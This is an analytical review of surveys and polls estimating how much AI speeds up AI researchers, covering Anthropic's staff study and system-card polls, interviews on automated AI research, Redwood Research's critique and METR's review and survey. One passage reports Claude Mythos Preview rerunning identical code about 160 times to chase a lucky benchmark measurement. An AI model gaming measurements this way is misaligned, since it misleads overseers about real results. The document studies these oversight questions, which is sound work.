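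Some employees' contact with colleagues had also changed. One estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. About half of the interviewees said they worked with their teams as before, and a few were glad not to take up other people's time. But several saw an effect on mentoring. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but acknowledged that they now got better answers and learned faster. Another said that people early in their careers would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Much of this is senior staff's opinion of junior staff, and Anthropic had the data to check part of it.

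Many researchers couldn't say what their own job would be in a few years. One said their work had shifted 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Another was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually do everything, and a third felt they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". Some missed the act of programming, including one who had done it for 25 years, while others found that they had mainly liked what it produced.

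### The company's interest in the answer

Anthropic sells Claude to software teams, and a 50% gain at Anthropic itself would appeal to those customers. The study appeared on 2 December 2025. Willison (2025) noted the same day, in the blog post *Anthropic acquires Bun*, that Anthropic had just announced that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release.

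Anthropic acknowledges most of the study's weaknesses. Employees who gave their names may have described Claude too favorably, and people with strong opinions about it were more likely to reply. People's memories of how they worked a year earlier are unreliable. Anthropic's staff get new models early, so the results probably don't apply to other workplaces. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were no longer the newest models when the study came out. Anthropic recommends anonymous surveys for future research, and it has since also polled its staff for its safety documents.

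Anthropic's report is less cautious about METR's trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. It replies that the conditions that slowed METR's developers down, such as large codebases they already knew well, resemble the tasks that Anthropic's staff prefer not to delegate. The staff may therefore have learned to choose the right tasks, which is plausible and would make some of the reported gain real. But METR's developers were also confident, and a survey can't show whether people choose tasks as well as they think they do.

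To its credit, Anthropic published the questionnaire and unflattering findings about skill loss, loneliness and the small share of work that staff could hand over. Unfortunately, it withheld the forecasts and the breakdown by role, which readers interested in AI research would most like to see.

### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own field

Earlier studies had interviewed small groups about automated AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined a company with thirty AI copies of each employee, all thinking thirty times as fast as a human. The eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) judged engineering tasks easier to automate than finding ideas. Field, Douglas and Krueger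 interviewed more people than both studies combined, and asked mainly about risks and how to address them.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an anonymous interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so previously. Nine were at universities: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students. The remaining five worked at nonprofits and other companies. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten were professional contacts or were recommended by people already interviewed. The professional contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study.

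The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI develops more advanced AI, which then does the same faster and better, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given by 18, was that it would make every other risk worse by speeding up the development of all AI capabilities, including harmful ones. Seventeen feared that governments and other institutions would fall behind. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else, and six worried that people would lose their jobs or their relevance, which some of Anthropic's staff also feared for themselves.

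The order of the questions matters here because interviewees had already spent most of the conversation on automated AI research when the interviewer asked how it compared with other risks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a far larger survey by University College London, which asked researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Among 3,718 answers, malicious use was the most common theme, at 10.6%. Only 3.4% named a threat to human existence, 4.0% the control of AI systems, and 1.6% the speed of development. Automated AI research was not common enough to have its own category.

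These results are compatible. A researcher who writes "misinformation" in a survey's answer box may still call automated research a severe risk after discussing it for forty minutes. But the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers, most of whom don't seem to think of the subject first.

### What they agreed on

Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which models become very good at programming, then at machine-learning research, and people gradually become less involved. At first, AI would speed researchers up but still need their oversight. One company researcher hoped for a tool like Claude Code that would make coding five times faster. Later, AI would take on whole pieces of a project while people set the direction, and finally it would run complete cycles of research without them.

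Fifteen interviewees also distinguished carrying out research from knowing what research to do, and many of them expected the second to be harder to automate. A doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Two interviewees thought that models could already produce plenty of ideas but that good judgment about them was scarce. Epoch AI's interviewees had made a similar distinction a year earlier, and Anthropic's staff applied it in practice by keeping decisions about "taste" for themselves.

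Several interviewees tracked progress using METR's measure of the longest task an AI agent can complete on its own, with length defined as the time the task takes a person. One company researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months and would reach forty hours, a full working week, after five more doublings, or twenty months from the autumn of 2025. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that AI has since reached other milestones, including top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and systems that produce research papers.

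### Why company and university researchers differed

Interviewees disagreed about whether each improvement would make the next one easier, so that progress would keep accelerating. Sixteen voiced some scepticism, although very few rejected the idea outright. Interviewees also disagreed about how much AI still lacked. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, Field counts 12 who expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most researchers at frontier companies were in this group. University researchers were more divided, and several thought a conceptual breakthrough was necessary first.

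The researchers differed less about the danger. Twenty of the 25 ranked automated research among the most serious risks, including at least four of the nine university researchers.

Company researchers tended to explain the gap by saying that they had watched models improve inside their companies and remembered confident objections that turned out to be wrong. There is some evidence that people further from this work did underestimate progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly collects predictions from a panel of experts, asked about a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published this forecast, an OpenAI model had reached 33%. Even if company researchers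 are right about coding, diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power could still limit how much research as a whole speeds up.

Interviewees at companies themselves raised selection as another explanation. People who believe that AI will transform the world leave universities to work on it, so companies would be full of believers even if nobody changed their mind after joining. The four former employees had seen the same progress up close, yet their views were mixed, which suggests that seeing it is not always enough to convince people. But they may have left because they had doubts, and four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

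Sceptics argued that AI companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, because investors are drawn to a company that seems close to automating research. This explains public statements better than anonymous interviews, in which a researcher gains little by exaggerating. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary. Most people wouldn't ask for limits on their own industry in order to sell its products. But the companies' leaders signed too, and investors who hear that a technology is dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. Staff who hear such warnings from their leaders every week may come to believe them sincerely.

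Universities have their own pressures, so scepticism there may not reflect the evidence alone. Interviewees said that academic culture rewards criticism and that academics remember decades of failed promises about AI. One said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being taken for "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher suggested that academics feared for their funding. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

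Larger surveys raise the possibility that staff at a handful of frontier AI companies hold different views from everyone else, including most of their colleagues in industry. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists and those of people in industry, but its median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies did. Karanam also found that the share worried about human extinction was the same in universities and in industry, but "industry" includes many companies that train no frontier models.

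Some prominent academics have since taken the possibility seriously in public. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both known for their university research on neural networks, co-wrote the essay with Chan, Winter and others, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that an intelligence explosion is possible but describe the evidence for one as preliminary. Because people choose their co-authors, the essay is weak evidence of what the average professor believes.

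### How much 25 interviews can support

Interviews like these are a good way to learn people's reasons. They show that by the autumn of 2025 researchers at several frontier companies were regularly discussing the automation of their own jobs, with encouragement from their leaders, and they give a good idea of where informed people expected that automation to stall. The proportions are much less reliable. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, a count of 20 would be consistent with about 60% to just over 90% of the population. The sample was not random, and many people were included because they had written about self-improving AI or knew somebody who had.

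Field and colleagues acknowledge the sampling problem. They also acknowledge that Field alone devised the categories and that nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. For the charts that compare groups, they had Claude sort the transcripts. The sample prompt in their appendix includes each interviewee's type of organisation along with the transcript. Leaving it out would have been safer, because it could bias Claude towards classifying a company researcher's vague answer as bullish, which would widen the gap under study.

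Some counts are also less exact in the abstract than in the results. Field and colleagues write in the abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep advanced systems for internal use, but in the results that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this. They also write in the abstract that almost everyone favoured measures to increase transparency, while in the results they mention five people who clearly preferred these measures to fixed limits.

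The comparison between companies and universities rests on the smallest numbers of all. Suppose that six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine university researchers had seen a clear path to automation. Even if affiliation had no bearing on which ten of the sixteen held this view, chance would produce a gap between the two groups at least that wide about one time in seven.

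## September 2025 to October 2026: staff polls in Anthropic's safety documents

Anthropic also polls its staff to help decide which safeguards a new model needs. When it releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how the company tested it for dangerous abilities. Several of these cards include a small poll in which Anthropic's researchers and engineers say how much the model adds to their productivity and whether it could do a junior colleague's job.

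### Why a company polls its researchers before a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. In 2025, two of its thresholds concerned AI research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a model crosses the lower threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company, and the higher one if it can dramatically speed up the improvement of models. Anthropic worries that AI progress could become too fast for its methods of assessing and limiting risk. If a model crosses the lower threshold, the company has to identify the main risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it has reduced them.

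For a time, automated tests were enough to show that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher. In one set of tests, the model attempts scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Anthropic decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 in September 2025, but later models scored 0.604 (Claude Opus 4.5), 0.612 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 0.65 (Claude Mythos Preview). A score above 0.6 doesn't show that a model can do the job, because the tasks are short and well defined, while a junior researcher has to manage vague projects that last for weeks, so Anthropic needed other evidence once models passed the threshold.

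The company argues that testing a model on a representative set of research tasks could cost more and be less effective than measuring what the model does for Anthropic's own researchers. It used staff opinion as a substitute, and relied on it increasingly. For Sonnet 4.5, the staff poll confirmed what the tests already indicated. For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic combined the poll with general impressions of the model. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on a poll of sixteen people.

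### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic had already included an internal survey in the card for the earlier models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the results of four later polls. A gain of 100% means a person gets twice as much done.

| Model | Respondents | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Reported productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | No: 7 | 15% to about 100% |
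| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly very heavy users | No: 18 (2 said it came close) | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Already: 2. Likely within three months: 3. Unlikely: 11 | 30% to 700%, median 100%, mean 152% |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | Already: 1. Even chance within three months: 4 | About 300% (fourfold), from a separate survey |

The seven people who judged Sonnet 4.5 spent over two hours trying it on their own research tasks, taking notes and keeping transcripts, before they estimated their gain. Six gave estimates of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, half the average gain staff had reported in the study Anthropic ran a month earlier. Four of the seven said most of their gain came from Claude Code and not from any improvement over the previous model.

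Anthropic had set a rule for interpreting the answers. It would treat the poll as evidence against a replacement if fewer than half of the participants said yes and the median gain was below threefold. The rule was lenient, because the poll could still have counted as reassuring if three of the seven had said that the model could do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic also considered participants' comments, so it could have reached a stricter verdict than the rule required.

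It kept the rule for Opus 4.5 but asked a very different group, recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code most. The median gain was four times that of the previous poll, two months earlier. Some of that increase probably came from the better model, but the change of respondents makes it impossible to say how much. Anthropic later explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to hand over to an AI system, but that people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

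For Opus 4.6 the company therefore included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs. It also changed the question. Participants now said whether it was more likely than not that, within three months, better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task.)

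Five of the sixteen said that this was likely or had already happened, yet Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16. Several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or reporting very small gains of their own. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had meant a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

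Checking was sensible because the answers conflicted, but Anthropic describes no similar conversations with the eleven who said no. Some of them may have imagined a harder threshold than the official one, or might also have changed their minds if asked. Following up only with the people who said yes can lower the count but not raise it. An employee may also find it easier to withdraw an awkward answer than to defend it to the team preparing a release.

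Anthropic didn't treat the result as conclusive. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as crossing the threshold would have required, so the poll made less practical difference than its prominence in the card suggests.

The next poll concerned Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems. By then Anthropic had rewritten its policy to define the threshold as the ability to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. It still asked staff about the lower threshold of replacing an entry-level employee. This time it held no follow-up conversations, though it suspected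 they would have reduced the number of positive answers.

Before any follow-up, 31% of respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher or soon would. The figure for Mythos Preview was 28%, even though Anthropic described that model as a large step forward. With so few respondents, chance could easily hide a real increase. People may also change their idea of a junior researcher's job as models improve, and start to see whatever a model can't yet do as the essential part.

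The comments may be more informative than the counts. In both polls, staff said the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and show good taste. Respondents who judged Opus 4.6 thought it had the "raw power" for the job, and it had sometimes finished a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day with some help. Those who judged Mythos Preview added that it was poor at verifying its work. In an example Anthropic gives from daily use, the model optimised some code and then ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try for a lucky measurement.

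Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because of experience of this kind, not because of the poll. The company admits that the basis for such a judgement is hard to explain to outsiders.

Anthropic did not poll staff for every release, and it lists no staff survey among the AI research evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It continued to compare its models with its employees, and in June 2026 it judged Mythos 5 still well below its human engineers. METR's external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

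### How one answer moves the average

The median gain in the Opus 4.6 poll was 100%, but the mean was 152%, because one person reported a gain of 700%. If all sixteen respondents gave a number, the mean of the other fifteen was (16 × 152 − 700) / 15, or about 115%, so that one answer raised the mean by 37 percentage points.

Anthropic did not publish the individual answers, but this invented set matches its figures: one person at 30%, three at 50%, two at 75%, four at 100%, two at 150%, two at 200%, one at 300% and one at 700%. The median is 100% and the mean rounds to 152%. Only four of the sixteen people in this set report a gain as large as the mean, so the mean describes a typical respondent poorly.

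Anthropic describes the Opus 4.6 estimates as more modest than those from earlier polls of very heavy users. The mean did fall, from 220% to 152%, but the median was 100% both times. If only a few fewer people gave very high estimates, that would be enough to explain the whole change.

For Mythos Preview the company used a geometric mean, which gives very high answers less influence than an ordinary mean does. It is the nth root of the product of all n answers, with each gain expressed as a multiple (a gain of 100% is 2). In the invented set, the geometric mean is about 2.2, between the median of 2 and the ordinary mean of 2.52. One or two extreme answers would therefore not produce a geometric mean of 4 unless the sample was tiny.

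### A fourfold gain and Anthropic's explanation

The fourfold figure comes from a separate survey, in which technical staff estimated their productivity with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. In the card, Anthropic does not give the question or the number of respondents. It says that the answers varied widely and that the geometric mean was "on the order of 4×". It also says that it takes the result seriously and that the figure matches its own experience.

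Under its new policy, Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a reason for alarm, and its staff said they were working four times as productively. Anthropic also found that its models' rate of improvement had recently risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one.

Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic keeps the details of this secret. The rise in its measurements came before Mythos Preview, so it can't reflect that model's help with research. When the company investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the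 model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The remaining reason, which concerns the survey directly, is that researchers who work faster still need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic combined the reported productivity gain with its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and got an overall speed-up of less than twofold. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress this way would require a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the reported one.

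Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but the numbers allow a rough reconstruction. If the speed of AI progress rises as a fixed power e of researchers' productivity, then 40^e = 2, which makes e about 0.19. The link is very weak, since a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3 (4^0.19).

### Redwood Research's objection

The best-known criticism of the figure is *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It argues that a real fourfold gain would be far more significant than Anthropic suggests, and that the gain is probably not real.

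The author takes "four times as productive" to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but getting four hours' work from every technical employee in each hour. That work includes thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding. The author calls this measure "serial labor acceleration", and it is close to value uplift applied to the whole company.

The next step is an estimate of how such a gain would affect AI progress. Suppose that progress in algorithms and methods depends on labour and on computing power for experiments, and that two thirds of all AI progress comes from those methods while the rest comes from larger training runs. If staff become L times faster and computing power stays the same, the pace of AI progress is

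(2/3) × L^a + 1/3.

The exponent a represents how much labour matters compared with computing power. The author's best guess is 0.55, but values from 0.3 to 0.7 seem somewhat plausible. The table shows what each value implies.

| Exponent a | Pace of AI progress if staff are 4 times faster | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
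| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

On the author's best guess, a fourfold gain nearly reaches Anthropic's threshold of two. Even with the lowest exponent, reaching the threshold takes less than the fortyfold gain that Anthropic mentions. According to the author, the required gain would be about eightfold under a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author therefore asks Anthropic to publish its own model or let outsiders examine it, since the company appears to be using it to make decisions.

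A fourfold gain would also be evidence about how advanced the models already are. If the gain were real, the author would expect an AI system able to take over a company's coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4, and one that matches human AI researchers in about 2.5 years instead of 5. Nearly all of this change comes from concluding that today's models are closer to those milestones, rather than from expecting faster progress from now on.

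The last premise is that nothing else suggests such a radical situation. The author's best guess is that Mythos Preview makes Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times faster overall and about 1.75 times faster at research engineering. The author believes well-informed employees would give figures closer to 1.5 than to 4. So either Anthropic has evidence of something extraordinary and has mentioned it in passing, or its staff were answering a different question.

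The second explanation is much more likely, and the two figures can both be correct. An employee might work 30 hours a week without AI and spend another 10 directing agents. If the agents' output would have taken 130 hours by hand, the whole week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, a fourfold speed-up. But if the agents' output is worth only as much as 30 hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's work has risen from 40 hours' worth to 60, or 1.5 times as much. An employee asked about "productivity" could honestly give either figure.

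The author lists two other things respondents might have meant. One is how many times more staff the company would need to do equally well without AI. This number would be higher than the serial one, because extra colleagues help less than faster ones. The other is the share of work that AI does. An employee whose code is 90% AI-written might call that a tenfold gain, though the actual gain could be far smaller.

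The essay also points out a flaw in Anthropic's argument that its measurements reflect earlier models. If weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more, so the age of the measurements is not reassuring. This is correct, but it matters only if AI caused the earlier rise, and Anthropic's interviews suggest that it didn't.

### What readers replied

On the discussion forum LessWrong, readers of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered other explanations for the high figure. One reader pointed to bottlenecks, which could leave a company hardly any faster even if most employees were four times faster. Bottlenecks also occur within one person's job, and people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it speeds up before they think of the tasks that now hold them back.

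Another reader replied that a company would move people and money towards whatever was slowing it down, which should recover some of the loss. The essay's author accepted the point about bottlenecks but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap between 4 and 1.55. That doubt seems right, because bottlenecks between teams explain why the company gains less than its employees do, and the author's low estimate already describes the gain from employees' labour.

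Several readers distrusted the survey. One recalled the overestimates in METR's early-2025 trial and thought AI researchers had even stronger reasons to believe in their own models, but agreed that the models had improved enormously since then and estimated a gain close to the author's. Another reader noted that Anthropic had been releasing products very quickly, which is outside evidence of faster work, at least in coding. The author also had other sources, including conversations with Anthropic's employees.

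Another reply quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from a podcast released on 13 February 2026. He estimated that coding models gave "maybe" a 15–20% "total factor speed up", up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. That month, the median respondent to the Opus 4.6 poll reported a gain of 100%. If Amodei meant the pace of AI progress, his estimate implies a labour gain of about 45% to 60% under the essay's formula. This is well below what the staff reported and close to what the author believed about the stronger Mythos Preview. But Amodei did not define the phrase, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

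One reader divided the fourfold figure by the mean for Opus 4.6 (4 / 2.52 = 1.59) and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. But the fourfold figure is a geometric mean, 2.52 is an ordinary mean, and different people answered the two surveys. Dividing by the geometric mean of the invented answers above would give a ratio of about 1.8. Neither ratio reliably measures how much better the newer model was.

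Anthropic responded to the demand for details by publishing more about the Mythos Preview survey, including how it interpreted the answers, in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), was struck by the large gap between the number of respondents who thought a replacement for a junior researcher was "already here" and the number who thought it likely within three months. By this account, most respondents did not expect a full replacement. They were almost evenly split on whether the model could handle ambiguous week-long tasks, and were more confident about week-long tasks with a clear scope.

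### METR's review

Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 poll in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic reasoned that because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers, the risk from automated research of any kind was very low. The model had passed most of the automated tests, so the claim that it could not easily do that job rested mainly on the sixteen answers.

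METR thought the poll gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, a small error, though one person is 6% of a sample of sixteen.

The small sample would be a problem on its own. If the sixteen had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, zero positive answers would have been consistent with up to about 17% of the whole staff saying yes. Five positive answers, the number before the follow-up, would have been consistent with anywhere from 11% to 59%. A model might also be able to replace junior researchers in one area but not in others. Anthropic said it would expect positive answers across most or all areas if a model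 had crossed the threshold, but a sample of sixteen can include only a few people from each area.

METR's other main objection, which would apply to a poll of any size, was that a question about replacing a junior researcher doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automates anyone's job, and the speed-up could itself be dangerous. The poll did also ask about productivity, and the median respondent reported a doubling, which is not reassuring if taken literally.

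METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated research in an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the risk report.

### Better questions

METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress. In its essay, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and to admit it if it considers the survey a low-effort exercise. Redwood also wanted named leaders, such as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, to give their own estimates using a precise definition.

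The two sets of proposals differ on who should answer. METR wants more respondents. The essay places less weight on an unbiased sample and favors employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting. These employees are less likely to confuse a fourfold speed-up with a fourfold gain in value, but they may also share assumptions about where AI is heading. A company could survey both groups and report their answers separately, which would show how much the choice of respondents affects the result.

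Narrower questions would help too. Chan and colleagues' question about the speed-up on a single task is easier to answer than one about a person's overall productivity. A surveyor could also ask how much of the week the task took before AI, and whether the person would have done it without AI. The essay similarly suggests that surveyors collect detailed accounts from employees and calculate the gain themselves, discounting low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

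The author would most like an outside organisation to run the surveys and put the same questions to staff at every large AI company. Anthropic's own polls are hard to compare with each other because the company has changed the respondents, the question and the type of average from one model to the next. Comparing companies is even harder. For example, OpenAI's figures on its researchers' coding agents come from records of what the agents did, so they can't be compared with a median of sixteen people's estimates.

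## February to April 2026: METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR collected usable survey responses from 349 technical workers. METR suspected that people tend to think about speed when asked how much AI helps them, while surveyors usually want to know about value. It therefore asked one question about speed and three differently worded questions about value, then compared the answers.

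METR's trials were also becoming harder to run. In a trial METR described that February, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial was missing the tasks where AI probably helped most. A questionnaire can still cover those tasks, although it can't measure how long they take.

### Who took part

The respondents were 129 academics and PhD students (37%), 87 software engineers (25%), 71 researchers (20%), 48 founders and managers (14%) and 14 people in none of these groups. METR counts academics separately, so the 71 researchers presumably work mostly in companies and nonprofits. The labels describe occupations, not fields, so some of the 200 researchers and academics may not work on AI.

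METR recruited participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts, and about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It paid roughly 70% of the participants an average of $200 each, about $50,000 in total. The money probably attracted some people who wouldn't have answered out of enthusiasm for AI alone. METR still warns that people who complete a survey like this may have thought more about the subject than others, or hold unusual views on it.

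On average, the respondents had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code. About half lived in the United States and a quarter in Europe.

Earlier surveys of similar people were mostly smaller. METR lists Anthropic's polls of fewer than 20 people about two of its models, Anthropic's August 2025 study of 132 staff, and a Slack poll of 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview.

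### Four questions about one month

METR defined value broadly, as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This lets people in very different jobs answer the same question, but they may interpret it differently. A founder might think of revenue and a doctoral student of progress on a thesis, so if both report a doubling, they are not describing the same kind of gain.

A hypothetical example shows how the four answers become multipliers. A doctoral student spent last month running experiments, drafting a paper and building a website for her project, using AI throughout.

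| What METR wanted to know | Her answer | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: how long the same tasks would have taken without AI | 3 months | 3 / 1 = 3 |
| Value in months: how long she would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work | 2 months | 2 / 1 = 2 |
| Value in copies: how many people just like her, but without AI, her team would need to replace her | 3 people | 3 |
| Value as a fraction: how much of the month's value she would have produced without AI | 50% | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

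Her speed answer includes the weeks it would have taken to build the website by hand. For the months question, she can leave the website out and spend the time on something more useful, so her answer is lower. She asks for three copies instead of two because the copies would have to divide the project and keep each other informed.

The months and fraction questions should give about the same multiplier. If a worker needs two months to produce a certain value without AI, she should produce about half of it in one month without AI. The two answers match exactly only if she works at a steady pace. If she would be less productive in her second month without AI than in her first, she would need more than two months to produce the full value, even if she produced 50% of it in the first.

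### What they answered

The median speed uplift was 3. The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question.

The median uplift in value was 1.4 or 2 depending on how the question was worded, which is a gain of 40% or 100%. The same people were describing the same period, so the change of wording alone made the median gain two and a half times as large. Surveys by different organisations rarely use the same wording, so differences between their results may partly reflect how the questions were asked.

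METR isn't sure which kind of average suits these data. It thinks the geometric mean could make sense if people's errors are multiplicative, so that someone whose true uplift is 2 is as likely to answer 4 as 1. It considers this a minor problem compared with the fact that nobody knows how to infer the pace of AI progress from individual answers.

For one of the value questions, METR also asked respondents to estimate the multiplier for a year earlier and forecast it for a year ahead. The median estimate was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. On these figures, the multiplier grew by about 54% in the first year, and respondents expected it to grow by 25% in the second. Going by the averages, most of the rise from 1.3 to 2 came while people were taking up coding agents.

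METR notes that the first two estimates agree with earlier self-reports. Developers in its early-2025 trial believed that AI made them about 32% faster, and the median respondent to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 poll reported a doubling. But the developers in the trial had greatly overestimated the effect of AI, so agreement with their self-reports isn't evidence that the survey's estimates are accurate. METR treats the figures as plausible estimates of what its participants believe.

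### Answers in an unexpected order

METR had written the fraction question to match the months question, and was surprised to find a meaningful discrepancy between them. The conversion into multipliers can't be the cause. Taking the reciprocal of every answer reverses their order but leaves the middle one in the middle, so the median converts exactly. (Averages don't. If two people answer 25% and 75%, their multipliers are 4 and 1.33, with a mean of 2.67, while the reciprocal of their average answer is 2.)

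METR had also expected the copies question to produce higher answers than the months question, because several people working in parallel lose time to coordination. The answers didn't clearly show this. Perhaps few respondents thought about coordination when they pictured a team of copies. Some may also have felt they had to answer in whole numbers of people, which makes an uplift of 1.4 hard to express.

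The fraction question can also be misread. A respondent might report the share of the work that AI did instead of the share of the value that would be missing without it. Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold figure describes the same confusion. Someone who lets an agent write 80% of her code could answer that she would have produced only 20% of the value without the agent, which converts to an uplift of 5. Respondents differed over which version of the value question they found most intuitive, but METR got broadly similar results when it used each person's preferred version.

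Speed came out higher than value, as METR had predicted, but it had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it and AI does nothing for the rest of her work, her speed uplift is already

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

Her value uplift could be barely above 1, as in the dashboard example. METR had expected many cases like this.

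The gap between speed uplift and value uplift should depend on how unevenly AI speeds up different tasks. In METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code changes, making code changes five times as fast gives a speed uplift of 3 on the new mix of tasks and a value uplift of 2.24. If code changes become only twice as fast, the figures are 1.5 and about 1.41, so it makes little difference which one a surveyor asks about. The survey's medians were 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, a somewhat wider gap than in the fivefold example but a much narrower one than in the website example.

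The gap between the speed and value figures may be modest because people do less low-value work, such as building unimportant websites, than METR supposed. Some respondents may instead have answered the speed question by thinking of the work they did before AI, for which METR's theory predicts a speed uplift below the value uplift. Or they may have kept thinking about speed when METR asked about value, in which case the value figures are too high. This last explanation is the most worrying because METR wrote the value questions to prevent that mistake, and it fits METR's impression that people commonly think in terms of speed.

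### Who reported larger gains

Respondents who used AI more, had used AI tools for longer, used Claude Code or Codex, or worked at startups reported larger gains in value. These are probably not four separate findings, because the same person can belong to several of these groups.

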